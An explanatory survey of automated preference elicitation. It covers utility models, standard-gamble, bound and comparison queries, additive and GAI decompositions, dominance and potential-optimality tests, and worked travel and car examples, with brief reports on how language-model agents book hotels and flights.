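# Automated preference elicitation: what to ask, when to stop asking, and how to decide on partial knowledge of a person's utilities

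## What does an automated system have to find out about a person's preferences?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, usually by asking, so that someone else can choose or recommend on that person's behalf. Travel agents and financial advisers do it informally, and decision analysts have used formal interviews for decades. In automated preference elicitation, a computer program, the *system*, asks the questions and then chooses or recommends for the *user*, the person whose preferences count.

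Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) describes applications ranging from product websites to clinical decisions. (A POMDP is a model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information.) Travel is a current example. In September 2026 Booking.com introduced Lola, an AI agent that can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026).

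A system that never asks about a person's preferences still acts on some set of preferences. When a language model books a hotel for a traveller who has stated none, it applies its own. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models pick hotel rooms in 3,600 tasks built from 179 real New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same listings. Models from the same developer also differed. GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point of review score were worth $107, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, as if it were worth $500. These are no longer the newest models, and the dollar amounts shift with the way the options are laid out, so the spread between models matters more than any single figure.

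Each question takes a person's time and effort and adds to their mental burden, according to *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026). There can also be too many options for a user to value each one. In the 2009 lecture *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, Boutilier described a car-rental problem in which 26 variables produced 61 billion possible configurations.

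### Decisions, outcomes and utilities

A *decision* is something the system can pick, such as a particular booking. An *outcome* is the complete result of a decision, and its *attributes* are the features that describe it, such as fare, duration, number of stops and arrival time. One decision can lead to several outcomes, because a traveller may miss a connection. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

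A *utility function* measures how strongly a user prefers each outcome x by giving it a number, u(x). A common convention sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The *expected utility* of a decision d is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(x given d) × u(x)

Suppose a traveller can book either a tight connection or a later direct flight. The tight connection has an 80% chance of arriving at noon and a 20% chance of arriving the next morning. The later flight is certain to arrive that evening. If the traveller assigns a utility of 1 to arriving at noon and 0 to arriving the next morning, the tight connection has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The traveller should take the tight connection if arriving in the evening has a utility of 0.75, but the later flight if it has a utility of 0.9.

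Both users rank the three arrivals in the same order, so a ranking cannot determine which option to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin-flip lotteries, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10, and the second lottery would then have the higher average, 5.

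Strength of preference also matters when there is no risk. If a user prefers nonstop flights to one-stop flights at the same fare, the system still cannot tell whether they would pay another $150 for a nonstop. A ranking also doesn't show whether the second-best flight is nearly as good as the best or much worse, which matters when the best flight has sold out or the system cannot tell which flight is best.

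### Three kinds of question

The *standard gamble* measures strength of preference directly by comparing a certain outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. For the evening arrival, the system would ask, "You can arrive this evening for certain, or take a ticket that gets you there at noon with probability p and tomorrow morning otherwise. At what p would the two be equally good?" If the user answers 0.75, the evening arrival has utility 0.75, since the lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

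The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices among lotteries fit some utility function exactly when they meet four conditions: the person can compare any two lotteries, the comparisons are never circular, no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else, and parts that two lotteries have in common make no difference to the choice between them.

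People often break the last condition. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. This is a problem for the standard gamble, which always compares a certain outcome with a lottery. Users who give certainty extra weight will probably demand too high a p, so the system will record too high a utility.

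People may also find it hard to name a probability. A *bound query* avoids this by fixing the number and asking for a yes or no: "Would you rather arrive this evening for certain than take an 80% chance of noon and a 20% chance of tomorrow morning?" A yes means the utility of the evening arrival is above 0.8. Boutilier noted in *2534 Lecture 3* (2011), his course notes on utility elicitation, that such questions are easier to answer but provide much less information. If each question halves the remaining interval, a system needs seven of them to place a utility within a hundredth. For the traveller above, though, the one question at 0.8 is enough, because a yes favours the later flight and a no favours the tight connection, whatever the exact utility.

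In a *comparison query*, the system asks which of two outcomes the user prefers, such as "Would you take the nonstop flight at $450 or the one-stop flight at $300?" The query involves no probabilities, and an answer of "nonstop" means that u(nonstop, $450) is greater than u(one-stop, $300). A single answer shows only which outcome the user prefers, but several can put bounds on how strong the preference is. If the same user would take the one-stop flight if the nonstop fare were $550, then avoiding the stop is worth between $150 and $250 to that user.

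### Recording what is still unknown

After a few answers, many utility functions usually still fit everything the user has told the system. A small example has three flights and two possible utility functions. Flight A is cheap and slow, flight B is fast and expensive, and flight C is between them in price and speed. The function u1 describes a traveller with time to spare, and u2 describes one in a hurry. Each figure is what the flight is worth to the user in dollars, after subtracting the fare.

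| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | $400 | $200 | $300 |
| Under u2 | $350 | $650 | $600 |

The system does not know which row describes its user. It can record that ignorance in two ways.

One is a *feasible utility set*, written U, which contains every utility function consistent with the answers so far, with no probabilities attached. Here U contains u1 and u2. If the user prefers A to B, the system removes u2, leaving only u1. In realistic problems, U contains infinitely many functions, and each informative answer removes some of them. Some questions remove none, such as "Is flight A worth more than $300 to you?", because the answer is yes under both u1 and u2.

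The other is a *prior over utilities*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.5 on each row, and users give the wrong answer to a comparison one time in ten. If a user reports preferring A to B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of u1 from 0.5 to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. The other row keeps a probability of 0.1, which later answers can raise again. With a plain feasible set, one mistaken answer can permanently remove the user's real utility function. However, the system needs a prior to begin with, and it may have no good source for one.

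Both records normally rest on the assumption that the user has one utility function, which does not change during the questioning. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and also assumes that answers contain no errors. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests AI agents in shopping and travel with simulated users, played by language models, who do not fit the assumption of a fixed utility function. In its opening example, a user wants a flight to New York, forgets to mention dates, has a budget that no flight meets, and realises that checked luggage matters only when an option that includes it appears. An early question about luggage would not have helped, because the preference did not exist yet. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested but since superseded, satisfied all of a user's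 preferences less than 30% of the time.

Boutilier had conceded something similar in 2009, when he listed as one drawback of standard questions that they leave users no room to explore or construct their preferences. The assumption that preferences are fixed is still useful, because without it, it is hard to define what a good question is.

### The loop, and the questions it leaves open

Most methods in the field share one procedure. Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, gives it in roughly these steps:

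1. Start with a belief about the user's utility function, whether a feasible set or a prior.
2. Ask a question.
3. Observe the answer and update the belief.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the belief meets some condition for stopping.
5. Recommend the option that is best according to the final belief.

The procedure leaves open which question to ask, what the stopping condition should be, and what "best" means when the belief still covers several utility functions. In his 2009 lecture Boutilier called the whole difficulty the "preference bottleneck". He began with two familiar problems, breaking preferences into parts and assessing precise trade-offs, and then listed four others. One concerned the sources of preference information. The remaining three were these:

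- "what preference info is relevant to the task at hand?"
- at what point is the effort of asking "worth the improvement it offers" in the quality of the decision?
- "what decision criterion to use given partial utility info?"

Boutilier's *Research Interests*, an undated web page, lists nearly the same three questions: which information is "most relevant to a specific decision problem", how best to weigh the burden of elicitation against its benefit, and what would be "suitable means of making decisions with incomplete preference information". The second is a little broader than when to stop, because it also covers which questions to ask.

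How a system decides on partial knowledge of a person's utilities affects what it asks and when it stops asking. Viappiani pairs each decision rule with its own way of choosing questions. A system that recommends the option with the best guaranteed utility looks for the question that most improves that guarantee. One that recommends by average utility under a prior looks for the question with the largest expected gain in that average. One that uses minimax regret, a rule that limits how much the user could lose by not getting the best option, looks for the question that most reduces that possible loss.

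Suppose the person's earlier answers put the utility of the evening arrival between 0.6 and 0.9, with every value in that range equally likely, and the tight connection has an expected utility of 0.8. A cautious system that judges each booking by its lowest possible expected utility books the tight connection, because 0.8 is higher than 0.6. A system that uses the average also books it, because 0.8 is higher than 0.75.

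Suppose both systems can ask whether the evening arrival is worth more than 0.72. If the user says yes, the range becomes 0.72 to 0.9, with an average of 0.81, so the averaging system switches to the later flight. The cautious system compares 0.8 with 0.72 and keeps its original choice. If the user says no, neither system switches. The cautious system therefore has no reason to ask, even if answering takes no effort. For the averaging system, a yes has a probability of 0.6 and brings a gain of 0.01, so the expected gain is 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It should ask only if the bother of answering lowers the user's utility by less than that.

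## How can preferences over many attributes be split into parts?

The traveller at the end of the last section had one unknown utility, for arriving in the evening. Most choices involve far more unknown utilities, because every combination of attribute values is a separate outcome. With n attributes that can each take k values, there are k^n outcomes, so ten attributes with four values each give more than a million.

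Even a much smaller problem can exhaust the person answering. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) describes the choice of a prenatal test using five attributes: the test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy ends early, what the woman learns about the fetus, and whether she can have another successful pregnancy. These produce 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplifying and removing very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so 66 would take more than six hours. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

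Systems usually ask about a few attributes at a time and combine the answers. This works only if the user's preferences can be split in the way the system assumes.

### One term for each attribute

The simplest assumption is an *additive utility*, a sum with one term per attribute:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ is a *local value function*, which runs from 0 for the worst value of attribute i to 1 for the best. The *scaling constant* λᵢ is the amount of utility the user gains when that attribute goes from worst to best. Boutilier's course notes give an example with cars:

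| Colour (λ = 0.2) | Body (λ = 0.3) | Power (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Red: 1.0 | Two-door: 1.0 | 350 hp: 1.0 |
| Blue: 0.7 | Four-door: 0.8 | 280 hp: 0.7 |
| Grey: 0 | Hatchback: 0.2 | 150 hp: 0 |
| | Wagon: 0 | |

A red two-door car with 280 hp has utility 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Ten local values and three constants are enough to calculate the utility of all 36 possible cars.

A user has an additive utility function exactly when they are indifferent between any two lotteries with the same *marginals*, meaning that each value of each attribute has the same probability in both. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of a red two-door car and a grey wagon, and another gives equal chances of a red wagon and a grey two-door car, all with the same engine. Both offer a 50% chance of red and a 50% chance of two doors. They differ only in which colour goes with which body, so a user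 with an additive utility function is indifferent between them.

The sum follows from this indifference in a few steps. Take two attributes and any reference outcome (r₁, r₂). The user is indifferent between an even chance of (x₁, x₂) or (r₁, r₂) and an even chance of (x₁, r₂) or (r₁, x₂). The two lotteries therefore have equal expected utility, and rearranging gives

u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂) − u(r₁, r₂)

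On the right, each term varies at most one attribute, so the utility is a sum of single-attribute terms.

Additivity lets the system ask *local queries*, which mention only one attribute. For colour, it can ask, "If everything else about the car stayed the same, what probability of getting red rather than grey would make the gamble as good as getting blue for certain?" An answer of 0.7 means that blue has a local value of 0.7, on a scale from 0 for grey to 1 for red. The user need not think about the engine, because it contributes the same amount to both options.

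Local queries can't reveal the scaling constants, because every local value function runs from 0 to 1 however little the attribute matters. A second user with the same local values, but with the constants for colour and power swapped, would give identical answers to every local query. But the first user prefers a blue two-door with 350 hp to a red two-door with 280 hp, while the second prefers the red one.

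To find the constants, the system needs *global queries*, which are about whole outcomes. It chooses a reference outcome, then asks for the utility of the outcome that has attribute i at its best value and every other attribute at its reference value. It does the same with attribute i at its worst value, and the difference between the two utilities is λᵢ. For n attributes this takes 2n utilities, or n if the reference is the worst outcome. With a grey 150 hp wagon as the reference, the constant for power is the utility of a grey 350 hp wagon. The first user would find that wagon as good as a 50% chance of the best car and a 50% chance of the worst, so the constant is 0.5.

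### When one attribute changes the value of another

Now take someone choosing a holiday who would like to go somewhere far away and cares about business class mainly on long flights:

| | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hour flight | 0 | 0.1 |
| 11-hour flight | 0.4 | 1 |

Business class adds 0.1 on the short flight and 0.6 on the long one, so no single term for the cabin can be right. These preferences also fail the lottery test. An even chance of short-haul economy or long-haul business has expected utility 0.5, while an even chance of short-haul business or long-haul economy has 0.25. Yet each cabin and each flight length has probability 0.5 in both lotteries.

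Interactions like this seem common, at least in medicine. Chajewska and Koller report that earlier researchers looked for additive structure in databases of patients' utilities and rarely found it. An interaction can also reverse a preference. In an example from *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024), a buyer wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and wants black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one.

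*Generalized additive independence* (GAI) allows for such cases by giving each term a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Suppose that arriving late at night bothers the holidaymaker more after a long flight. Flight length then belongs with both the cabin and the arrival time:

u(length, cabin, arrival) = u₁(length, cabin) + u₂(length, arrival)

Peter Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 and proved that such a sum exists exactly when the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination of values *within each group*. The two flight lotteries above no longer have to be equally good, because they combine length and cabin differently. If every attribute is in a group of its own, GAI is the additive model. A single group containing all the attributes can represent any utility function but makes it no simpler.

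When groups overlap, the separate terms lose their meaning. Suppose a late arrival lowers utility by 0.05 after the short flight and by 0.3 after the long one, compared with arriving in the afternoon. Subtracting 0.6 from every long-haul entry in u₁ and adding 0.6 to every long-haul entry in u₂ leaves the total utility of every holiday unchanged. But the u₁ entry for long-haul economy falls from 0.4 to −0.2, below the 0 for short-haul economy, as if the user now preferred the short flight. Since both versions describe the same user, it makes no sense to ask that user for an entry in u₁. In an additive model, only a constant can move from one term to another, so the differences within each term stay the same.

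### Asking about a group without describing everything

Gonzales and Perny avoided the ambiguity in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (2004) by using standard gambles over whole outcomes, organised by a graph of the overlapping groups. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005), Braziunas and Boutilier objected that people can't manage comparisons of whole outcomes with more than a handful of attributes. They showed that nearly all the questions can be limited to one group of attributes if the system fixes the values of a few neighbouring attributes.

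A group's *conditioning set* contains every outside attribute that shares some other group with one of its members. Suppose the holiday also involves a hotel and a neighbourhood, which form a third group. The conditioning set for length and cabin is only the arrival time, because arrival shares a group with length. The system fixes arrival at a reference value and asks: "Assume you arrive in the afternoon. You can have an 11-hour flight in economy for certain, or a gamble between an 11-hour flight in business and a 2-hour flight in economy. What chance of the business flight would make the two options equally good?"

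The holidaymaker answers 0.4. If the system had left out the arrival time and the user had pictured landing late at night, the three utilities would have been 0.7, −0.05 and 0.1, and the user would have been indifferent at 0.2 instead. The system doesn't need to mention the hotel and neighbourhood, because they contribute the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Moving 0.6 between u₁ and u₂ doesn't change the answer either, because the answer depends only on their sum at a fixed arrival time.

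Fishburn's theorem gives the rule for putting the pieces back together. With afternoon and economy as reference values, the utility of a long business-class flight that lands late is

u(long, business, afternoon) + u(long, economy, late) − u(long, economy, afternoon) = 1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.7

The subtraction is needed because both of the other terms include the value of the long flight. Putting each group's local values on a common scale still requires the utilities of that group's best and worst combinations, with all other attributes at their reference values. This takes 2m global queries for m groups.

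The three models compare as follows when each of the five holiday attributes has four possible values. The third column leaves out entries that are redundant because utility can be moved from one term to another without changing the total.

| Model | Entries in the tables | Independent numbers | Utilities of whole outcomes to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no structure) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,022 |
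| Additive | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| GAI, three pairs | 48 | 43 | 6 |

The GAI model has more than twice as many entries as the additive one, but most of them are local, and it requires fewer of the difficult questions about whole holidays. The savings are much larger in the car-rental problem, which has 26 attributes and 61 billion configurations. Braziunas and Boutilier modelled it using 13 groups of at most five attributes each, with 378 parameters in total.

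Global queries may also be less pressing than local ones. In simulations in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007), some strategies that used only local queries removed most of the user's possible loss, though only strategies that included global queries brought it to zero. The simulated users answered from utility functions that had exactly the assumed groups, so the result doesn't show how well people handle a question that begins "Assume you arrive in the afternoon".

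### Using rankings instead of numbers

A system can avoid asking about gambles by collecting only rankings. A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram with an arrow from one attribute to another if the ranking of the second depends on the value of the first. The car buyer's CP-net has an arrow from make to body colour, with one ranking of colours for Ferraris and another for Porsches. Each ranking applies with all else equal, so the user can supply it by answering simple comparison queries. If every combination is available, the system can easily find the best one by choosing the best make, then the best colour for that make, and so on along the arrows.

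The holidaymaker prefers business to economy on both flights, so the ranking of cabins does not depend on flight length and the CP-net has no arrow between the two attributes. The CP-net does not record the difference between 0.1 and 0.6. It also leaves open whether long-haul economy is better than short-haul business, because each is better on one attribute. In the utility table, long-haul economy has a utility of 0.4 and short-haul business 0.1, so the wrong choice loses 0.3. Like any ranking, a CP-net does not record the size of that loss, so a system using one cannot work out whether another question is worth the user's time.

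A *UCP-net* keeps the arrows but adds utilities. Each attribute has a table of numbers that depend on its own value and the values of the attributes with arrows pointing to it, and an outcome's total utility is the sum of its entries, one from each table. The numbers must also match the rankings, so a value with a higher entry must make the whole outcome better, all else equal. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) treats UCP-nets as GAI models with extra restrictions, so any algorithm for GAI models also works on them. The utilities in a UCP-net give the size of a loss, but the system again has to ask for numbers.

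### Finding out which attributes belong together

All these calculations start from known groups. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues assumed the groups had already been supplied and called the problem of eliciting them "an important question left unaddressed". In 2007, Braziunas and Boutilier again took the groups as given.

It is difficult to ask users directly which attributes interact. Chajewska and Koller point out that the utility of one attribute's value has no intuitive meaning until one assumes something about the other attributes. A system could test whether cabin class and flight length interact by asking what business class would be worth on a short flight and on a long one. But with 26 attributes, there are 325 pairs to test and about 67 million possible groups of any size.

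Chajewska and Koller instead tried to learn the groups from other people's utilities. Their method assumes that the population contains a few types of people, each with its own groups and its own typical utilities. It searches for the combination of types and groups that best explains the data, adding or removing one attribute at a time and restarting at random. They applied it to interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, who had each rated 22 outcomes by two methods. For both sets of ratings, the best model had three types of women, and models in which the groups differed between types scored higher than models in which all types shared them.

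Chajewska and Koller's tests on artificial data give reason to treat those groups with caution. With three attributes and a single type of person, the method needed between 100 and 750 people to recover two overlapping groups. With two types it needed 1,000 to 5,000, and even then it was sometimes wrong about one attribute. With only 10 to 100 people, it always reported one additive type and one type with no independence, regardless of the true structure. The real study had 51 people, five attributes and three types. Chajewska and Koller accept that the database was too small to reveal the true structure. The finding that the structure of preferences differs between people is plausible, but it rests on the same small sample.

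Later methods mostly limited the size of the groups of attributes. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, gave an algorithm that learns efficiently when the maximum group size is known in advance. It learns a ranking, so the differences between the numbers it assigns do not measure strength of preference.

Herin and colleagues removed the limit on group size. Their method starts with a possible term for every group of attributes and fits them all to a set of rated examples. A penalty on the weight of each term pushes most of the weights to zero, and the groups that remain are the learned structure. They require each term to average zero over each of its attributes, so that the total utility can be divided among the terms in only one way. They compared this method with an additive model and a model that allows all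 pairs. The table shows the average error on ratings held back from training, for four of their six datasets.

| What people rated | Additive | All pairs | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates' psychological profiles | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Lecturers | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Job applicants to accept or reject | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Cities | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

Interactions matter a great deal for the lecturers and job applicants and not at all for the other two datasets, so additivity is a safe assumption only in some cases. Learning whether interactions matter took a lot of data. The lecturer and applicant datasets each had only four attributes but 1,000 ratings, 800 of them for training, which is far more than a user would provide before a decision such as booking a holiday. The errors also measure only how accurately a model predicts ratings. A model can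 misjudge options that the user would never choose and still recommend the right one, or be accurate on average but wrong about the top two.

The method becomes less reliable as preferences grow more complicated. In tests with ten attributes and 140 slightly noisy ratings, the error rose from 0.026 when the true function was additive to 0.085 when it had groups of up to four attributes. About a fifth of the groups the method found in the latter case were false. The number of possible groups doubles with every extra attribute, which Herin and colleagues list as an open problem.

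Herin (2025), in *Learning Preference Models*, extended the approach to comparisons between pairs of options, which are easier for people to give than ratings. The thesis still described learning GAI models without a limit on group size as "understudied". It also applied a related, more restricted model of interactions to 647 French divorce cases in which judges set a compensation payment. With 25 variables and interactions among at most three, the median error was 31.8%, against 33.3% for the best model without interactions. The gain was larger for payments below the median, at 27.2% against 30.1%. For payments above the median, the method found no useful interactions and relied on two variables, the amount requested and the amount offered.

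### What a missing interaction does to a guarantee

Methods based on minimax regret compute the *max regret*, an upper limit on how much utility the user can lose by not getting the best option. The calculation covers only utility functions of the assumed form, so the limit does not apply if the user's real function has an interaction that the model leaves out.

Suppose 0.1 of utility is worth $100 to the holidaymaker, so that business class is worth $100 on the short flight and $600 on the long one. A system that assumes additivity asks only about the short flight and learns that business class is worth $100 there. On the long flight, business class costs $250 more than economy, so every additive function that fits the answer makes economy better by $150. The system books economy and reports a max regret of zero, but the holidaymaker loses $350. More questions about the short flight would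 make the $100 estimate more precise without revealing the error.

If a prior over utilities covers only additive functions, the system cannot learn that a user's preferences are not additive, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. The system may instead become more and more confident in a function that does not describe the user.

Extra questions can reveal the mistake. In an additive model with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the scaling constants must add up to 1. With short-haul economy as the reference, the holidaymaker's constants are 0.4 for length and 0.1 for cabin, which add up to 0.5. A system that rescales them to 0.8 and 0.2 removes the evidence that the additive model doesn't fit. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking a few "redundant" questions, whose answers the model already predicts, to check that the groups fit the new user. A mismatch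 could also come from a careless answer, so the system may need to ask more than once. These checks conflict with the aim of asking as little as possible, because an efficient system would skip them.

Leaving out a real interaction invalidates the limit on the user's loss, while including an unnecessary one only adds parameters, because every additive function is also a GAI function with larger groups. A system that is unsure whether length and cabin interact can therefore put them in one group. If each has four values, this takes 16 table entries instead of 8, and the limit holds whether or not the two interact, provided the other groups are right.

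## Which preferences can be left unasked?

Splitting utility into small groups of attributes shortens the list of possible questions, but the car-rental model in the last section still has 378 parameters. A customer renting a car for the weekend will not answer 378 questions, and most of the answers would probably not change which car the system picks.

Preference information is *relevant* if learning it could change the choice. Relevance therefore depends on the available options and on what the system already knows. For example, once the traveller in the first section has put the utility of the evening arrival above 0.8, its exact value is irrelevant. A relevant question may still not be worth asking, because another question may help more or the gain may be too small to justify the effort of answering.

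### Outcomes that are not available

A car rental firm with no convertibles does not need to know how much a customer would enjoy one. Such gaps in what is available are common. Boutilier tested elicitation methods on a database of 100 apartments described by nine attributes. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, and at least 412 of them would match no apartment.

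Boutilier and colleagues wrote that preferences for infeasible outcomes are "not (directly) relevant". The word "directly" matters because a question about an infeasible outcome can reveal something about the feasible ones. Suppose the firm has no grey 150 hp or 350 hp wagons. In the additive car model, asking how good a grey 350 hp wagon would be would still reveal the scaling constant for power, which affects the utility of nearly every car the firm has. In a model with no structure, the answer would give no information about any other car.

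The system can also skip questions about an attribute that is the same for every available option. If all the cars are automatics, the transmission adds the same amount to each car's additive utility and cancels out of every comparison.

### Options that cannot be best

Option x *dominates* option y if x is at least as good under every utility function in the feasible set U:

min over u in U of [u(x) − u(y)] ≥ 0

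To check whether x is at least as good as y under every utility function in U, the system finds the function least favourable to x compared with y. If x still matches or beats y under that function, the system can drop y and stop asking about preferences that affect only y's utility.

An option is *potentially optimal* if at least one function in U ranks it as high as every other option:

max over u in U of { min over y of [u(x) − u(y)] } ≥ 0

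To test x for potential optimality, the system searches for the utility function most favourable to x and checks whether x still loses to any rival. If utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and each answer puts a linear constraint on those weights, both tests are *linear programmes*, problems with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers solve quickly. For 100 apartments, checking every ordered pair for dominance takes 9,900 programmes, while checking each apartment for potential optimality takes 100.

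The system can stop asking once one option dominates all the others, because no further answer could give it a reason to switch. This holds even if U still contains infinitely many utility functions.

An option eliminated because it is dominated or not potentially optimal does not need to be checked again. Each answer can only remove functions from U, so an option that dominates another will continue to dominate it, as Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) point out in *Preference Programming*. For the same reason, an option that is not potentially optimal cannot become so later. Both statements assume that the user never takes back an answer.

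### Why mixtures of utility functions matter

The three flights from the first section show how the two tests differ. Flight A is worth $400 under u1 and $350 under u2, flight B is worth $200 and $650, and flight C is worth $300 and $600. If U contains only u1 and u2, C is never best, because A is best under u1 and B is best under u2. But neither A nor B dominates C, because C is worth $100 more than B under u1 and $250 more than A under u2.

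*Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) extends dominance to sets of options. Options A and B together dominate C if, for each utility function, at least one of them is better than C. An option is potentially optimal exactly when no set of other options dominates it.

The result changes if U also contains weighted averages of u1 and u2. With weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, the flights are worth

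- A: 350 + 50w
- B: 650 − 450w
- C: 600 − 300w

C is at least as good as B when w is 1/3 or more, and at least as good as A when w is 5/7 or less. Between those two values, C is the best flight.

| Weight on u1 | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $360 | $560 | $540 | B |
| 0.5 | $375 | $425 | $450 | C |
| 0.8 | $390 | $290 | $360 | A |

Whether to include the mixtures depends on what u1 and u2 represent. If they differ because one traveller puts a higher price on each hour saved, there are surely travellers in between, and C is the right flight for some of them. But u1 and u2 might describe two purposes for the trip, such as a holiday and a job interview that afternoon. In that case there may be nothing in between, so C would not be best for any actual user.

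When a system records answers as linear constraints on weights, it automatically includes mixtures of the utility functions that fit those answers. If u1 and u2 both make x at least as good as y, so does any weighted average of them. If users are known to fall into a few distinct types, the system has to list those types separately, or it will ask questions about averages that match no user's preferences.

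C may be the best choice for a system that cannot find out which user it has, even when C is best for no possible user. If u1 and u2 are equally likely, the expected values are $375 for A, $425 for B and $450 for C. The calculation matches the middle row of the table, with the weight now read as a probability. Discarding C is therefore risky unless the system will be able to ask whether the user prefers A to B. Dropping a dominated option carries no such risk, because the option that dominates it has at least as high an expected value whatever the probabilities.

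Salo and Hämäläinen make a similar criticism of SMAA, which recommends the option most likely to be best. SMAA can never recommend an option like C when only u1 and u2 are possible, and they call this a "rather optimistic stance" towards incomplete information.

### Working from ranges and rankings

These tests grew out of attempts to let people give imprecise answers. White, Sage and Dozono's *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (1984) belongs to an approach called imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory (ISMAUT). The user can give ranges or rankings instead of exact scores and weights, and the method keeps every set of scores and weights that fits those answers.

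*Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) describes ARIADNE, a program built this way. A user might state that an attribute's weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, or that one weight is at least twice another. The program uses linear programming to find which options dominate which, and shows the result as a diagram. The user can then choose an option or make some of the statements more precise. ARIADNE also works in reverse, calculating what ranges of weights would fit the user's ranking of a few whole options.

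Weber's *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985) derives a set of utility functions from a person's overall ratings of hypothetical options. Salo and Hämäläinen cite Weber's *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987) for the point that complete preference information may be expensive, so it is worth examining what conclusions the incomplete information already supports.

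Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) treats dominance, potential optimality, and the consistency of the person's statements as separate questions. It covers additive and multiplicative utilities with unknown scaling constants, and derives a link between dominance and potential optimality in the additive cases.

When U includes mixtures, an option fails to be potentially optimal exactly when some lottery over the other options has a higher expected utility under every function in U. Suppose flight C were worth only $250 under u1 and $450 under u2. A coin flip between A and B would be worth $300 under u1 and $500 under u2, so C could not be best under any mixture of the two functions. No lottery over A and B beats the real flight C under both functions, because the chance of getting A would have to be above 1/2 to beat C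 under u1 but below 1/6 to beat it under u2.

Researchers in multicriteria analysis, which studies choices among options scored on several criteria, later used the same calculations under different names. In *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008), a person compares a few familiar options, and the computer considers every additive utility function U that fits the comparisons. Option a is *necessarily* preferred to b if it is at least as good under all of these functions, which is true when the minimum of U(a) − U(b) is at least zero. This is the dominance test. Option a is *possibly* preferred to b if it is at least as good under at least one of the functions, which is true when the maximum is at least zero. The minimum and maximum are each found with a linear programme, and *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024)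 still solves both programmes for every pair of options.

The two relations show which comparisons are worth considering. If a is necessarily preferred to b, the system can already infer the answer, apart from a possible tie. Asking about any comparison it can't infer adds at least one pair to the necessary relation. But Greco and colleagues want to rank all the options, so they need the order of even the two worst, which a system that only has to choose one option can ignore.

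If the person's answers contradict each other, no utility function fits them and the test results are meaningless. Greco and colleagues list three possible causes: the preferences are not additive, the person made a mistake, or the preferences are unstable or depend on a criterion that the model leaves out. Their method finds the smallest sets of comparisons whose removal would restore consistency and lets the person decide. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that removing statements automatically may discard the ones the person is most sure of. The system also has to restore any options it eliminated because of a withdrawn answer.

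### Plans with several decisions

Sometimes a person has to choose a plan rather than a single option. For example, a traveller who books a tight connection also has to decide what to do if they miss it. Benabbou and Perny represent such problems as *decision trees*, in which decisions alternate with chance events. A *policy* specifies what to do at every decision the person might reach.

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of decision rounds. If every decision has two options and each option leads to a chance event with two results, a tree with two rounds of decisions has 8 policies. With three rounds there are 128, and with five there are more than 2 billion.

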